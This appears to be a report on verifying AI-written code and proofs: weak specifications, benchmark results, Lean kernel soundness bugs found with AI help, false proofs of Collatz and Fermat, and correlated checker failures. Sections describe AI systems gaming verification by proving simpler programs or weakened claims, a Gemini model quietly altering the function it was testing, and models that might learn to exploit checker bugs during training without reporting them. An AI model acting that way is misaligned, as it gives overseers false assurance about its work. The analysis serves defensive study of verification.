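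Larger proofs are possible if the programmers design for them or an expert helps. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten agents built a small programming language and proved 52 theorems about it in a weekend, without de Moura touching the code. The slides from Lean's developers describe a much larger project, in which the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the part of the Move language that checks how programs use references to data. The project took 39,000 lines of Lean and 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas.

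The developers also admit that tools which generate obligations inside a proof assistant have scaled badly. In their tests, the time needed grew faster than the length of the program. They have built a replacement that avoids this on a simple test. They now hope to verify Signal, and say that a project of that size would be too slow without the replacement. De Moura cites a C compiler of 100,000 lines that AI agents wrote in early 2026, in two weeks and for under $20,000. Nobody had proved it correct, and he did not think AI could do it yet.

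### Bugs that come to light during a proof

Trying to prove a claim often shows that it is false. ImperialViolet describes spending hours on a proof and then realising that the claim could not be true. De Moura argues that this gives proofs an advantage over tests. If the tests and the code share a wrong assumption, the code passes, but someone attempting a proof must write the assumption down and eventually finds an obligation that cannot be proved.

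CLEVER, a benchmark with published, human-written reference specifications, provides the best evidence. The agents found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 specifications while trying to prove things about them. The benchmark's creators reviewed the findings and accepted all 80. An earlier study using property-based testing had flagged only 18 specifications. Attempting a proof can also expose errors in earlier proofs. De Moura reports that a team verifying Rabia, a method for getting several computers to agree, found an inconsistency in a previous verification that two other tools had missed.

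However, a failed proof is much weaker evidence of a bug than a counterexample. In the experiments by Amrollahi and colleagues, 382 programs passed their tests. The models proved 66 correct and found no counterexamples. The other 316 may contain bugs, or may be correct programs that the models couldn't prove. A team that treated every failed proof as a bug would reject a lot of sound code, but failed proofs are still useful warnings, and they exposed the errors in CLEVER.

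## Does the specification say what was wanted?

Trying to prove a program correct can expose a bad specification, as it did in CLEVER, but only if the error makes the proof fail. A specification that asks for too little makes the proof easier. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that returns the largest number in a list, and the system writes this:

```
maximum(nums):
    postcondition: result >= 0
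    return 0
```

Vempaty and colleagues show how a verifier can correctly accept a program that is plainly wrong. In their example, the program returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. The proof is valid and very short because the specification requires only that the result be at least 0.

A good postcondition for this task requires that the result be in the list and that no number in the list be larger than it. A program could return a million if the result didn't have to be in the list, or 3 if the list were allowed to contain a larger number. The specification also needs a precondition that the list isn't empty, since an empty list has no largest number.

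For a program that should return the largest number in a list, the postcondition "result >= 0" is too weak for [5, 3, 7], because it allows wrong answers such as 0. It is too strong for [−5, −3, −7], because it rules out the right answer, −3. No correct program can satisfy it for every list, so anyone who tried to verify one would soon notice the mistake. If one AI system writes both the program and the specification, the mistake can stay hidden, because a program that always returns 0 satisfies the postcondition.

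### Three questions about a verified program

People who call a program "verified" may mean that the verifier accepted it, that the proof refers to the specification, or that the specification captures what somebody wanted. Vempaty and colleagues measured these separately, starting with the 1,640 HumanEval programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in Dafny. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of them. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that used a *predicate* (a named true-or-false condition) or function from the specification. That last figure was 2.7% on one harder benchmark and 2.3% on another.

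Dafny still proved something about the other programs, such as that their loops end. The method, which Vempaty and colleagues had copied from another team, did not require more. The example in its prompt had no postcondition and instead listed the expected outputs in separate test code. Dafny assumes during verification that the program produces these outputs, and checks them only when the program runs. The system therefore worked as its designers intended, but it would be a mistake to read 99.1% as the share of programs proved to give the right answer.

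The 1.9% should also be read with care, because the check behind it only looks for named predicates. It would reject a doubling program whose postcondition is "result = 2 × x", a complete specification, because the formula uses no named predicate. It would also accept a named predicate that is always true. The finding that 94.7% of programs had no postcondition is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how the model wrote its postconditions. All of these results come from one family of models, and a different example in the prompt might have changed them a lot.

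Programs with a postcondition passed their tests less often than those without one, by 14.0 percentage points on HumanEval. The model may have written more specifications for difficult problems, so writing them may not have made the code worse.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose proof doesn't mention the specification. On one set of Rust problems, VCG produced 1,080 fully verified programs, and 124 of them (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On another set, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but Vempaty and colleagues don't claim that they caused every failure. Some programs may have failed because of a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the code that connects the program to the tests. Others may have run out of time, or the tests may have been wrong.

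### Testing a postcondition

The second set of problems came from a benchmark in *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), built from 1,006 programming-competition problems. Each problem has a specification, a Rust program that meets it, and a proof for the Verus verifier. A coding agent wrote most of the specifications, and human experts reviewed them.

Xie and colleagues then tested the specifications with a tool called Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a small program that takes an input and a proposed output and returns yes or no. For example, the requirement that no number in the list be larger than the result becomes a loop that compares the result with each number. The tool could convert 85% of the postconditions. It can't convert statements about all whole numbers, because the loop would never end, so people reviewed those by hand.

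A good postcondition must accept every correct output and reject every wrong one. The correct outputs come from running the verified program. The wrong ones come from five plausible but faulty versions of the program written by a language model, more faulty versions made by a mutation tool, and direct changes to correct outputs. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, the postcondition "result >= 0" would fail because it accepts 3 as the answer for [5, 3, 7].

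This process exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, about 6% of the benchmark, although the experts had already reviewed the specifications for completeness. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number isn't there. The specification didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

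Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's checks to the specifications of the 1,316 VCG programs that had both verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) of the specifications passed. A few of the rejections may be harmless, because the checks require the precondition to be equivalent to the benchmark's own. But bad specifications still seem to be much more common than the hidden-test failures suggest. A weak specification has no visible effect while the code is correct, but it doesn't protect against errors introduced when somebody later changes the code.

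### How well models write specifications

Xie and colleagues gave ten models one attempt at each task. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.16%. Given both the code and the specification, it produced an accepted proof for 13.82%. Given only the problem description, it produced all three for 6.76%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct code for 95.43% but a correct specification for only 27.24%. Xie and colleagues concluded that specifications and proofs were both bottlenecks.

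The conclusion about proofs was out of date within months. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark's code and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems the benchmark then had. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, for $1,792. This was an easier test than a single attempt in Verus, because the model could try ideas in Lean without limit and submit each proof up to 40 times. Feedback had already helped on the original task, where GPT-5.5's score on a sample rose to 48.5% after ten rounds. Even so, Lean accepted 944 of the proofs at the first submission. The work comes from Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier, but anyone with the proofs can recheck them.

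For programs of this size, the hard part is therefore now writing the specification, which the benchmark supplied. It is less clear how well the newest models write specifications, because most published measurements use older models.

In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) took 420 Python and Java functions from real projects and made about two dozen faulty versions of each. They counted a set of postconditions as complete if the correct function always satisfied it and every faulty version violated it. GPT-5 wrote complete sets for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java ones. For most of the five models tested, all from 2025, fewer than half of the postconditions that held for the correct function were also complete.

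A low score can be misleading if the test is too hard. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked models to write HumanEval specifications in Rocq. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then checked every model's specifications, including its own, by trying to prove that each one accepted the known right answers. Among the models, Gemini's own specifications scored highest, at 28.05%, but specifications written by human experts scored only 30.49% on the same test. Gemini's score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of its specifications, although 22% of them didn't compile.

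### Specifications for real repairs

Competition problems come with careful descriptions, unlike most bug reports. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds formal specifications to all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. One problem concerns a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that sometimes cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's frame and each side of the frame to touch at least one point. This repeats the maximum example for each side. Without the second requirement, an enormous frame that shrank the histogram to a dot would satisfy the specification.

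Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the problems without help. When it first had to write a specification and verify its code against it, the rate stayed between 83.8% and 85.6% across three verification tools. When the researchers gave it a correct specification, the rate rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions needed changing. With the specification, the rate was on average 6.9 points higher than for an agent that knew only which functions to change.

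In a separate test, the model had to write a specification from the bug report and the existing code. Three AI auditors examined each one, and 56% passed. The most common fault was covering only part of the behaviour the repair had to change, which occurred in 42.5% of the specifications. They were usually right about the functions they covered. Among the specifications the model had written for its own repairs, 92.3% failed the audit when the repair was unsuccessful, but 50.5% also failed when it was successful.

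The auditors also looked for mistakes that the hidden tests had missed. Of all the unaided repairs, 85.0% passed the tests, and the auditors found that 26.8% passed but differed from the official repair. That is nearly a third of the repairs that passed. The paper says a "quarter" because it counts the share of all 500 problems. As with the security patches, a difference is not always a defect.

Ma and colleagues claim that if the code verifies, the matching Python patch will fix the problem, but they say this claim "is not a proof". They acknowledge that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what the person who reported the bug meant. They also had to assume facts about existing functions that a repair calls but doesn't change. For Matplotlib, one assumption is that a function for thinning out points returns all of them when told to keep them all. Fuzzing tests each assumption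 against the real function.

The last gap is between the verified code and the code that runs. Two of the three tools verify a version of the repair written in Lean, or in a language built on it, while users run the Python patch. Nobody could run the Lean version directly, so an agent translated it into Python, and the team compared the translation with the patch on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Ma and colleagues call this translation the weakest link. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs and did much of the auditing, and the team inspected only some of the results by hand.

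### The danger of proving the wrong thing

These gaps support a more general argument against relying on AI-written proofs. If the program people care about is too complicated to verify, an AI system that has to produce an accepted proof can write a simpler program and prove that correct instead. The proof then doesn't cover the complicated parts, where bugs are most likely. Gemini did something similar with a test when it quietly corrected the sorting function it was supposed to be testing.

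The system can also leave the program unchanged but define the claim badly. Suppose the claim is that any number the program returns is the largest in the list. A program that runs forever satisfies this, because it never returns anything. Dafny normally requires a separate proof that the program finishes, but some verification methods don't.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a real example, a function that swaps capital and lower-case letters and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model wrote a precondition that excluded characters such as "+", and a postcondition that said only that a lower-case letter becomes some capital letter. A function that turned every lower-case letter into Q would satisfy this postcondition. The verifier accepted the correct function with this specification, and also with one whose only postcondition was "true".

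A specification can differ from what was wanted even if the AI system doesn't cheat, because the request may be ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request for a program to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The person might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], which keeps neither. A proof that the program does one of these is no use to someone who wanted the other. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is right. Mathematicians have the same problem when a formal theorem differs from the result they wanted.

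The simplest safeguard is to stop the AI system from changing the program or the claim. Serbanuta and colleagues let their agents fill in only the proof and required everything else to stay byte-for-byte identical. An agent that thought a theorem was false could return it with its reasons. This prevents changes during the proof, but not mistakes in the material the agent receives. Agents had rewritten 239 of the specifications for the new verifier, and software had converted the other 768. For 27 problems, the team had to rewrite part of the code or specification before the translation would work.

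Serbanuta and colleagues therefore tested the translations too. Using VeriContest's right and wrong outputs, they confirmed 658 of the 1,007 rewritten specifications. They relied mostly on review for the rest, and found no errors. But they reviewed only 40 of the 178 specifications in two groups, and by the 3/n limit, finding no errors in a sample of 40 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. They also ran the Lean versions of 105 programs, about a tenth of the total, on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the original Rust program's.

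### Can people check a specification more easily than code?

People can read the specification instead of the code, as the usual reply to the argument goes, and leave the proof to a machine. This works well if the specification is much shorter than the code, but in VeriContest it often isn't. Xie and colleagues report median lengths of 26 lines for the specification, 33 for the code and 94 for the proof, so reading the specification instead of the code saves little work.

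Experts can also miss errors in very short specifications. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. It should also have required every element in both lists to appear in the result. Automated testing with deliberately altered outputs found the gap.

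People may find it easier to judge an example than a formula. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and has the user choose the right output. For example, a user who wants the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] might have to decide whether the answer is [2] or [2, 2]. In a study of 15 professional developers that Lahiri cites, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with this help. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so the effect on large projects is unknown.

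Examples also help models correct their mistakes. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 programs. The verifier accepted some programs whose postconditions were too weak, but ordinary tests revealed the problem. Four programs had postconditions that were too strong or preconditions that allowed inputs they should have excluded. After the researchers added tests that were supposed to fail, the model corrected all four.

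If two people or systems write specifications separately, a verifier can sometimes prove that the specifications are equivalent. VeriContest does this for preconditions by proving that the model's version and the reference version allow exactly the same inputs. Equivalent specifications can still both be wrong if their writers made the same mistake.

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) uses a language model to write the specification in structured English and then check the code against it. Such a specification is easier to read and may be easier for the model to write. But a program that passes has no machine-checked proof, so anyone who relies on the result has to trust the model's judgement.

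### Which software has a short specification

A specification can be short when the goal is much simpler to state than to program. For compression, one line can say that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. One line can also say that a fast program must always give the same answer as a slow, simple one. Access rules can be short too, such as Cedar's requirement that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule that permits it. For encryption, a published standard usually supplies the mathematics, but people can still copy it wrongly, as the rounding error in libcrux shows.

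A compiler's specification can be stated in one sentence, that the compiled program must behave as the source program specifies, but that sentence relies on long definitions of both languages. Many competition problems are also harder to specify than they seem. One VeriContest problem is to give the digits of a number in reverse order. In the version by Serbanuta and colleagues, the specification contains a small recursive function that reverses the digits, so a reviewer has to check that function in order to trust the program being verified.

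Payroll software needs a specification about as long as the tax rules it follows, and nobody has a formula for whether people find a website easy to use. Preconditions and postconditions, the usual form of specification, can't describe even some ordinary maintenance. When Ma and colleagues extended their method to 266 larger tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 22 failed with every tool for this reason, and most of those only renamed or moved code.

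Developers can still specify part of a large program. Lahiri recommends matching the effort to the risk, from a few tests of likely misunderstandings to full specifications with proofs. In some narrow fields, a special-purpose language can describe the whole task precisely enough for software to generate the code. For an online shop, it may be enough to prove that no customer can see another customer's orders and to use ordinary testing for the page layout. That proof would not show that customers can see their own orders, so the developers would have to specify or test that separately.

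## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

A correct specification and an accepted proof guarantee nothing if the checker has a *soundness bug*, a fault that lets it accept proofs of false statements. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight such bugs, and AI models helped find at least five of them.

### Why proof assistants rely on a small kernel

Because the kernel checks every finished proof, mistakes elsewhere in a proof assistant rarely matter. As Lean's reference manual explains, this applies even to bugs in tactics, which users can write themselves. If a faulty tactic "proves" that n² + n is always odd, the kernel will reject the proof.

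No such check catches a mistake in the kernel itself. The simplest way to demonstrate one is to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that by definition has no proof. Every other statement can then be proved from it. For example, suppose the kernel has accepted that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so every number equals 0. Then 2 + 2 = 5, because both sides equal 0.

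The same thing happens outside arithmetic. Suppose someone has proved both a statement P and its opposite. Because P is true, "P or Q" is true for any statement Q. But P is also false, so Q must be true. Q could be a famous conjecture, or the claim that a program never leaks a password.

A soundness bug doesn't make existing proofs wrong. Most proofs never use the faulty part of the kernel, and anyone can identify those that did by rechecking them after the repair. The danger comes from proofs that a person or AI system has built to exploit the bug.

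### Honest and malicious proofs

Lean's official guidance distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The difference matters because a Lean file can run programs while Lean is processing it. Mathematicians use this feature to add notation and tactics. A tick in the editor is weak evidence that a malicious file's proofs are valid, because the file can use the same feature to change what the word "theorem" does, alter other files on the computer, or pass the kernel an object that ordinary source code could never produce.

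Rute (2025), who works on AI for theorem proving, asked for a checker that could withstand such files and wanted any failure of it treated as seriously as a kernel bug. Lean now recommends a tool called comparator. One file contains the user's exact statement of the theorem, and another contains the untrusted proof. Comparator processes the untrusted file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports the result as plain data, confirms that the theorem matches the user's statement and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and has the kernel check the proof separately.

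This protects the user only under certain conditions. Those listed in comparator's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, include a working sandbox and a correct kernel. The user must also not have compiled the untrusted file before, because that file could have changed the statement in the trusted file. The sandbox has had a weakness, and Lean's page for comparator gives a longer command that guards against it until a new version of Linux fixes the problem. The same page explains how to add a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust.

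### The bugs of July 2026

Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug involved *free variables*, which stand for things assumed only during an argument, such as x in "let x be an even number". Once the argument ends, x has no meaning, so a finished definition must not contain it. According to the release notes for a later version, Lean's kernel enforced this rule for theorems and ordinary definitions, but not for "opaque" definitions, whose contents are hidden from later proofs.

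According to Lean's release notes, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator keeps the untrusted file's programs away from the kernel, so the bug did not affect it.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a number that never reaches 1. Kumar's disproof had no visible gaps, and Lean accepted it.

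skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, and released it the same day as Lean 4.32.2.

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested types. In Lean, people define a type by listing the ways to build its values. A family tree, for example, could be a person together with a list of smaller family trees. This definition is nested because the type being defined appears inside another type, the list. To handle it, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary definition. But if the outer type has a parameter that none of its parts use, the parameter disappears from the auxiliary definition, and the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. The kernel could therefore accept a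 definition containing an expression that made no sense. Lean's ordinary front end does check that expression, so the bug could be triggered only by a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

Comparator did not help this time, because the bad definition was part of the exported proof and comparator passed it to a kernel with the same gap. Lean's notes for 4.32.2 acknowledge this and recommend that anyone dealing with malicious proofs also upgrade nanoda.

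Nanoda did check the spot that the official kernel missed, but the false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug. When a proof extracts one field from a structured value, it names the value's type, and the old nanoda didn't verify that name. The disproof exploited both bugs by filling the spot that the official kernel missed with an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suspects that both bugs were found around the same time because models had just become good enough to find them.

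### More faults in August and September

After these reports, the developers searched the kernel for similar gaps. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five soundness faults, including the two from July. Comparator alone would have stopped three of the five.

Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, describe three more. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models.

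One bug was in the kernel's cache of earlier results. To save time, the kernel recorded which expressions it had found to be equal, and if it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal too. But its equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so a direct comparison of a and c might not have found them equal. The result could therefore depend on which comparisons had come before, and a specially built input used this inconsistency to derive `False`. An OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits from the report, and nanoda caught both.

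Another bug arose when the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a proposition. It should have rejected the expression, but instead treated it as a non-proposition and skipped a safety check that applies only to propositions. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. This matters more than the Collatz case, which took two separate bugs in two checkers, because the same trick worked on both.

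The last fault was in the runtime, like the earlier memory-size overflow that a Claude agent found while testing lean-zip. The runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object and reuses the object's memory when the count reaches zero. It stored this count as a 32-bit number. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the count wrap around, causing the runtime to reuse memory that the kernel still needed. Checkers written in other languages were not affected.

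All three faults needed a deliberately constructed input, so the release notes say they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for people who compile only their own work. This is less reassuring when an AI model writes the proofs, because a team may consider the model's output its own work without knowing how the model got it accepted.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a “proof” a few lines long, which Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct.

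The trick relied on a disagreement between two versions of the same function. Lean gives each function a logical definition for use in proofs and usually also compiles it into fast machine code. This function extracts a piece of a text string. For a one-character piece starting at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returns an empty string, which is reasonable, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The proof used the definition to show that the piece was empty and the compiled code to show that it contained text. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

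The kernel made no mistake here. The proof used the `native_decide` command, which runs the compiled code and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. The kernel accepted this axiom without proof, as checkers do, and `False` does follow from contradictory assumptions.

Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, and that list exposes the trick. It normally contains at most three standard axioms, one of which treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The list for the false proof had a fourth entry, named after `native_decide`, which shows that the compiler has become part of the trusted computing base. The entry isn't evidence of cheating by itself, because honest authors also use the command for long calculations.

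Listing the axioms would not expose a kernel bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof, because that bug lets the kernel accept a false statement as derived, without any extra axiom.

Trail of Bits found the string bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review method. The developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code five days later.

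### Will models learn to exploit proof checkers?

People appear to have found most of these faults by using AI models to search Lean for them. A model could also find one during training and exploit it without reporting it, which would be more worrying. AI companies train models on Lean because its checker can score proofs automatically. If the checker has a soundness bug, training rewards an exploit as much as a valid proof, just as weak tests reward incorrect code.

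The reward for exploiting a proof checker is also unusually large. Suppose a model can honestly prove 3,000 of 10,000 training problems. Learning a new technique might raise that to 3,100. An exploit that proves `False` would solve all 10,000, including any that are false as stated. When the model can't solve a problem honestly, only an exploit earns any reward, so training on harder problems increases the pressure to find one.

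In December 2025, Rute wrote that AI systems had so far rarely used quirks of Lean to make bad proofs look good, but that this could become more common. Lean's notes attribute the three September faults to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests that OpenAI's models were looking for them on purpose. But the notes don't describe how the models found them, and some researchers wonder whether a model first found any of them by cheating during training.

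Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether, within a year, somebody will publish an AI-written Lean proof of an important result that passes comparator but is wrong. The flaw must take experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to find. It could also be a misleading statement of the theorem, so the bet is not only about the checker.

The other also expects more soundness bugs, and expects models to exploit them, but he is betting that people would notice. The Collatz disproof supports him, since reviewers and Claude could both see that it was a cheat. Rewriting its bad definition as ordinary source code immediately produces an error, because the front end does the check that the kernel omitted. Specialists can also examine Comparator's exported data safely, because it can't run code. Both worry about size, because a suspicious definition is easy to find in a short file,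 but an AI system can hide one in millions of lines.

De Moura argues that an independent kernel still works as a defence if users keep both checkers up to date, because the Collatz disproof needed a different bug in each. The developers also respond fast, and an hour from report to fix would be a good record for any software. After a fix, people can recheck old proofs, whereas fixing a security bug can't recover a stolen password. But for someone relying on a proof, the delay that matters starts when a person or a model first learns of the bug, and nobody can measure that.

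The claim that soundness bugs are rare is harder to judge. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) says that nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its whole life. Eight fixes in under eight weeks may mean that AI models have now found most of the bugs in Lean 4, or that many more remain. Aitel and Geer raised the same question about exploitable bugs in general. A few months of equally determined searching that found no new bugs would be better evidence that few remain than the speed of the repairs is.

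### Checking the checkers

Carneiro describes three ways to make a proof assistant more reliable: testing it, writing a second version independently, and proving the checker correct. He expects testing to help least, because soundness bugs usually occur where the developers didn't think an error was possible and so didn't write a test.

Lean4Lean, Carneiro's own checker, is an attempt at the other two. It is written in Lean, so people can use Lean to prove things about it. In 2024 it could already check all of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

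Proving the kernel correct is taking longer. In an online discussion among Carneiro, Song and colleagues (2023), Carneiro split the task into two theorems. The first is that the kernel accepts only what Lean's logical rules allow. The second is that those rules can never lead to `False`. Mathematicians can prove the second only by assuming a somewhat stronger theory, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Carneiro was more worried about the first, because "in a big program there is a lot of room for trivial errors". The faults of 2026 fit that view, since the developers described the Collatz bug as a mistake in the program, not in the logic.

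By 2024 Carneiro had also found an error in his earlier handwritten proof about Lean's rules, so some of his published theorems became conjectures again. He still thinks they are true, and the error doesn't affect the argument that Lean is consistent. But proving that the checker works requires at least some of them. Nested types, the source of the Collatz bug, are among the last parts missing from the verification.

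The Lean Kernel Arena tests proof checkers on valid proofs, invalid proofs and unclear cases, and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* reports that Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs and wrongly rejected 7 of 150 valid ones. Those seven errors are safer than accepting invalid proofs would be. Many of the tests seem to reproduce known bugs, so the perfect score on invalid proofs shows that Lean4Lean doesn't have those bugs but doesn't rule out others.

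The number of checkers has grown quickly. Breitner (2026) counted five in February 2026, three of them complete. Several newer ones can now check all of Mathlib, whose exported proofs run to 112 million lines. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the fastest takes 63 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for Lean4Lean. Running several checkers on every proof therefore takes little compute.

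More checkers don't necessarily mean more independent ones. Lean4Lean's treatment of types is a port of the official kernel's, and it had the Collatz bug too. It also runs on Lean's runtime, so it lacks the protection that checkers in other languages had against the counting fault. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes another entrant that is a modified copy of nanoda. However, Lean4Lean apparently did not have the September bug that got past both the official kernel and nanoda.

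Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode by asking why Lean's kernel does so much. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he contrasts Lean with systems that keep complicated features outside the kernel. HOL Light, a relative of Isabelle, has a kernel of about 500 lines, with no built-in rules for recursive functions or for types like the family tree. Code outside the kernel has to construct them from simpler principles and prove each step, so a mistake in that code normally makes a proof fail, as a faulty tactic would, rather than producing a false theorem.

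Lean 4's record supports him. Carneiro lists three features that its developers added to the kernel, mostly for speed: arithmetic on very large numbers, nested types, and a direct way to extract fields from structured values. Nested types caused the Collatz bug, and field extraction was involved in the September bug that also made nanoda accept a false proof. Lean uses an outside library, GMP, for large numbers, and since September its build has rejected older versions of GMP because their bugs could make Lean accept false results.

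But a small kernel has drawbacks too. Lean's kernel can run recursive functions while checking a proof, which would be slow if every step of the calculation needed its own justification. Lean also stores complete proofs that nanoda and the other checkers can read, whereas Isabelle normally doesn't keep them in that form. And a small kernel doesn't rule out mistakes. Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and that another could turn up at any time.

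Lean's developers are now trying to get some of the same benefit without replacing the kernel. Breitner's new tool, lean-inductive-models, translates complicated type definitions into simpler ones and checks the translation. It caught both exploits that OpenAI's agent built from the equality bug.

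## Do several checks fail independently?

Someone who distrusts one proof checker or reviewer can add a second. If each check misses 1% of defects and the two fail independently, together they should miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely, the combined rate is higher. The September trick that fooled both Lean's official kernel and nanoda shows that even separately written checkers can fail together. When a shared cause makes several checks fail at once, engineers call it a *common-mode failure*.

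### Why the multiplication goes wrong

Checks can fail together even if nobody copied anyone else's work, because some defects are harder to find than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the consequences for a method in which several people each write a version of the same program and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. The same mathematics applies to checks.

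Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses a particular defect. It is small for easy defects and large for hard ones, and its mean over all defects is the miss rate of a single check. Two independently chosen checkers both miss a given defect with probability θ². Over all defects, therefore,

joint miss rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks leaves out the variance in how likely a check is to miss each defect. Because a variance is never negative, two checks of the same kind will, on average, both miss a defect at least as often as the multiplication predicts, and exactly as often only if every defect is equally hard to find.

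Suppose 99% of defects are easy and a checker misses 0.1% of them, while the other 1% are hard and it misses half. One check then misses about 0.6% of all defects. Squaring that gives 0.0036%, but the true joint rate is

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.25%,

which is about 70 times higher. A defect that has escaped one checker is probably a hard one, so another checker of the same kind has a 42% chance of missing it too. Adding a third only halves the joint rate again, to about 0.125%.

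Eckhardt and Lee considered a vote among programs that each fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion. With the spread of difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it takes 17. Adding programs can even make the vote less reliable. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a larger vote is more likely to return the wrong answer for it. Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how difficulty varies in practice, so the 17 is only an illustration.

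### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program from the same specification to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

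Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have shared none.

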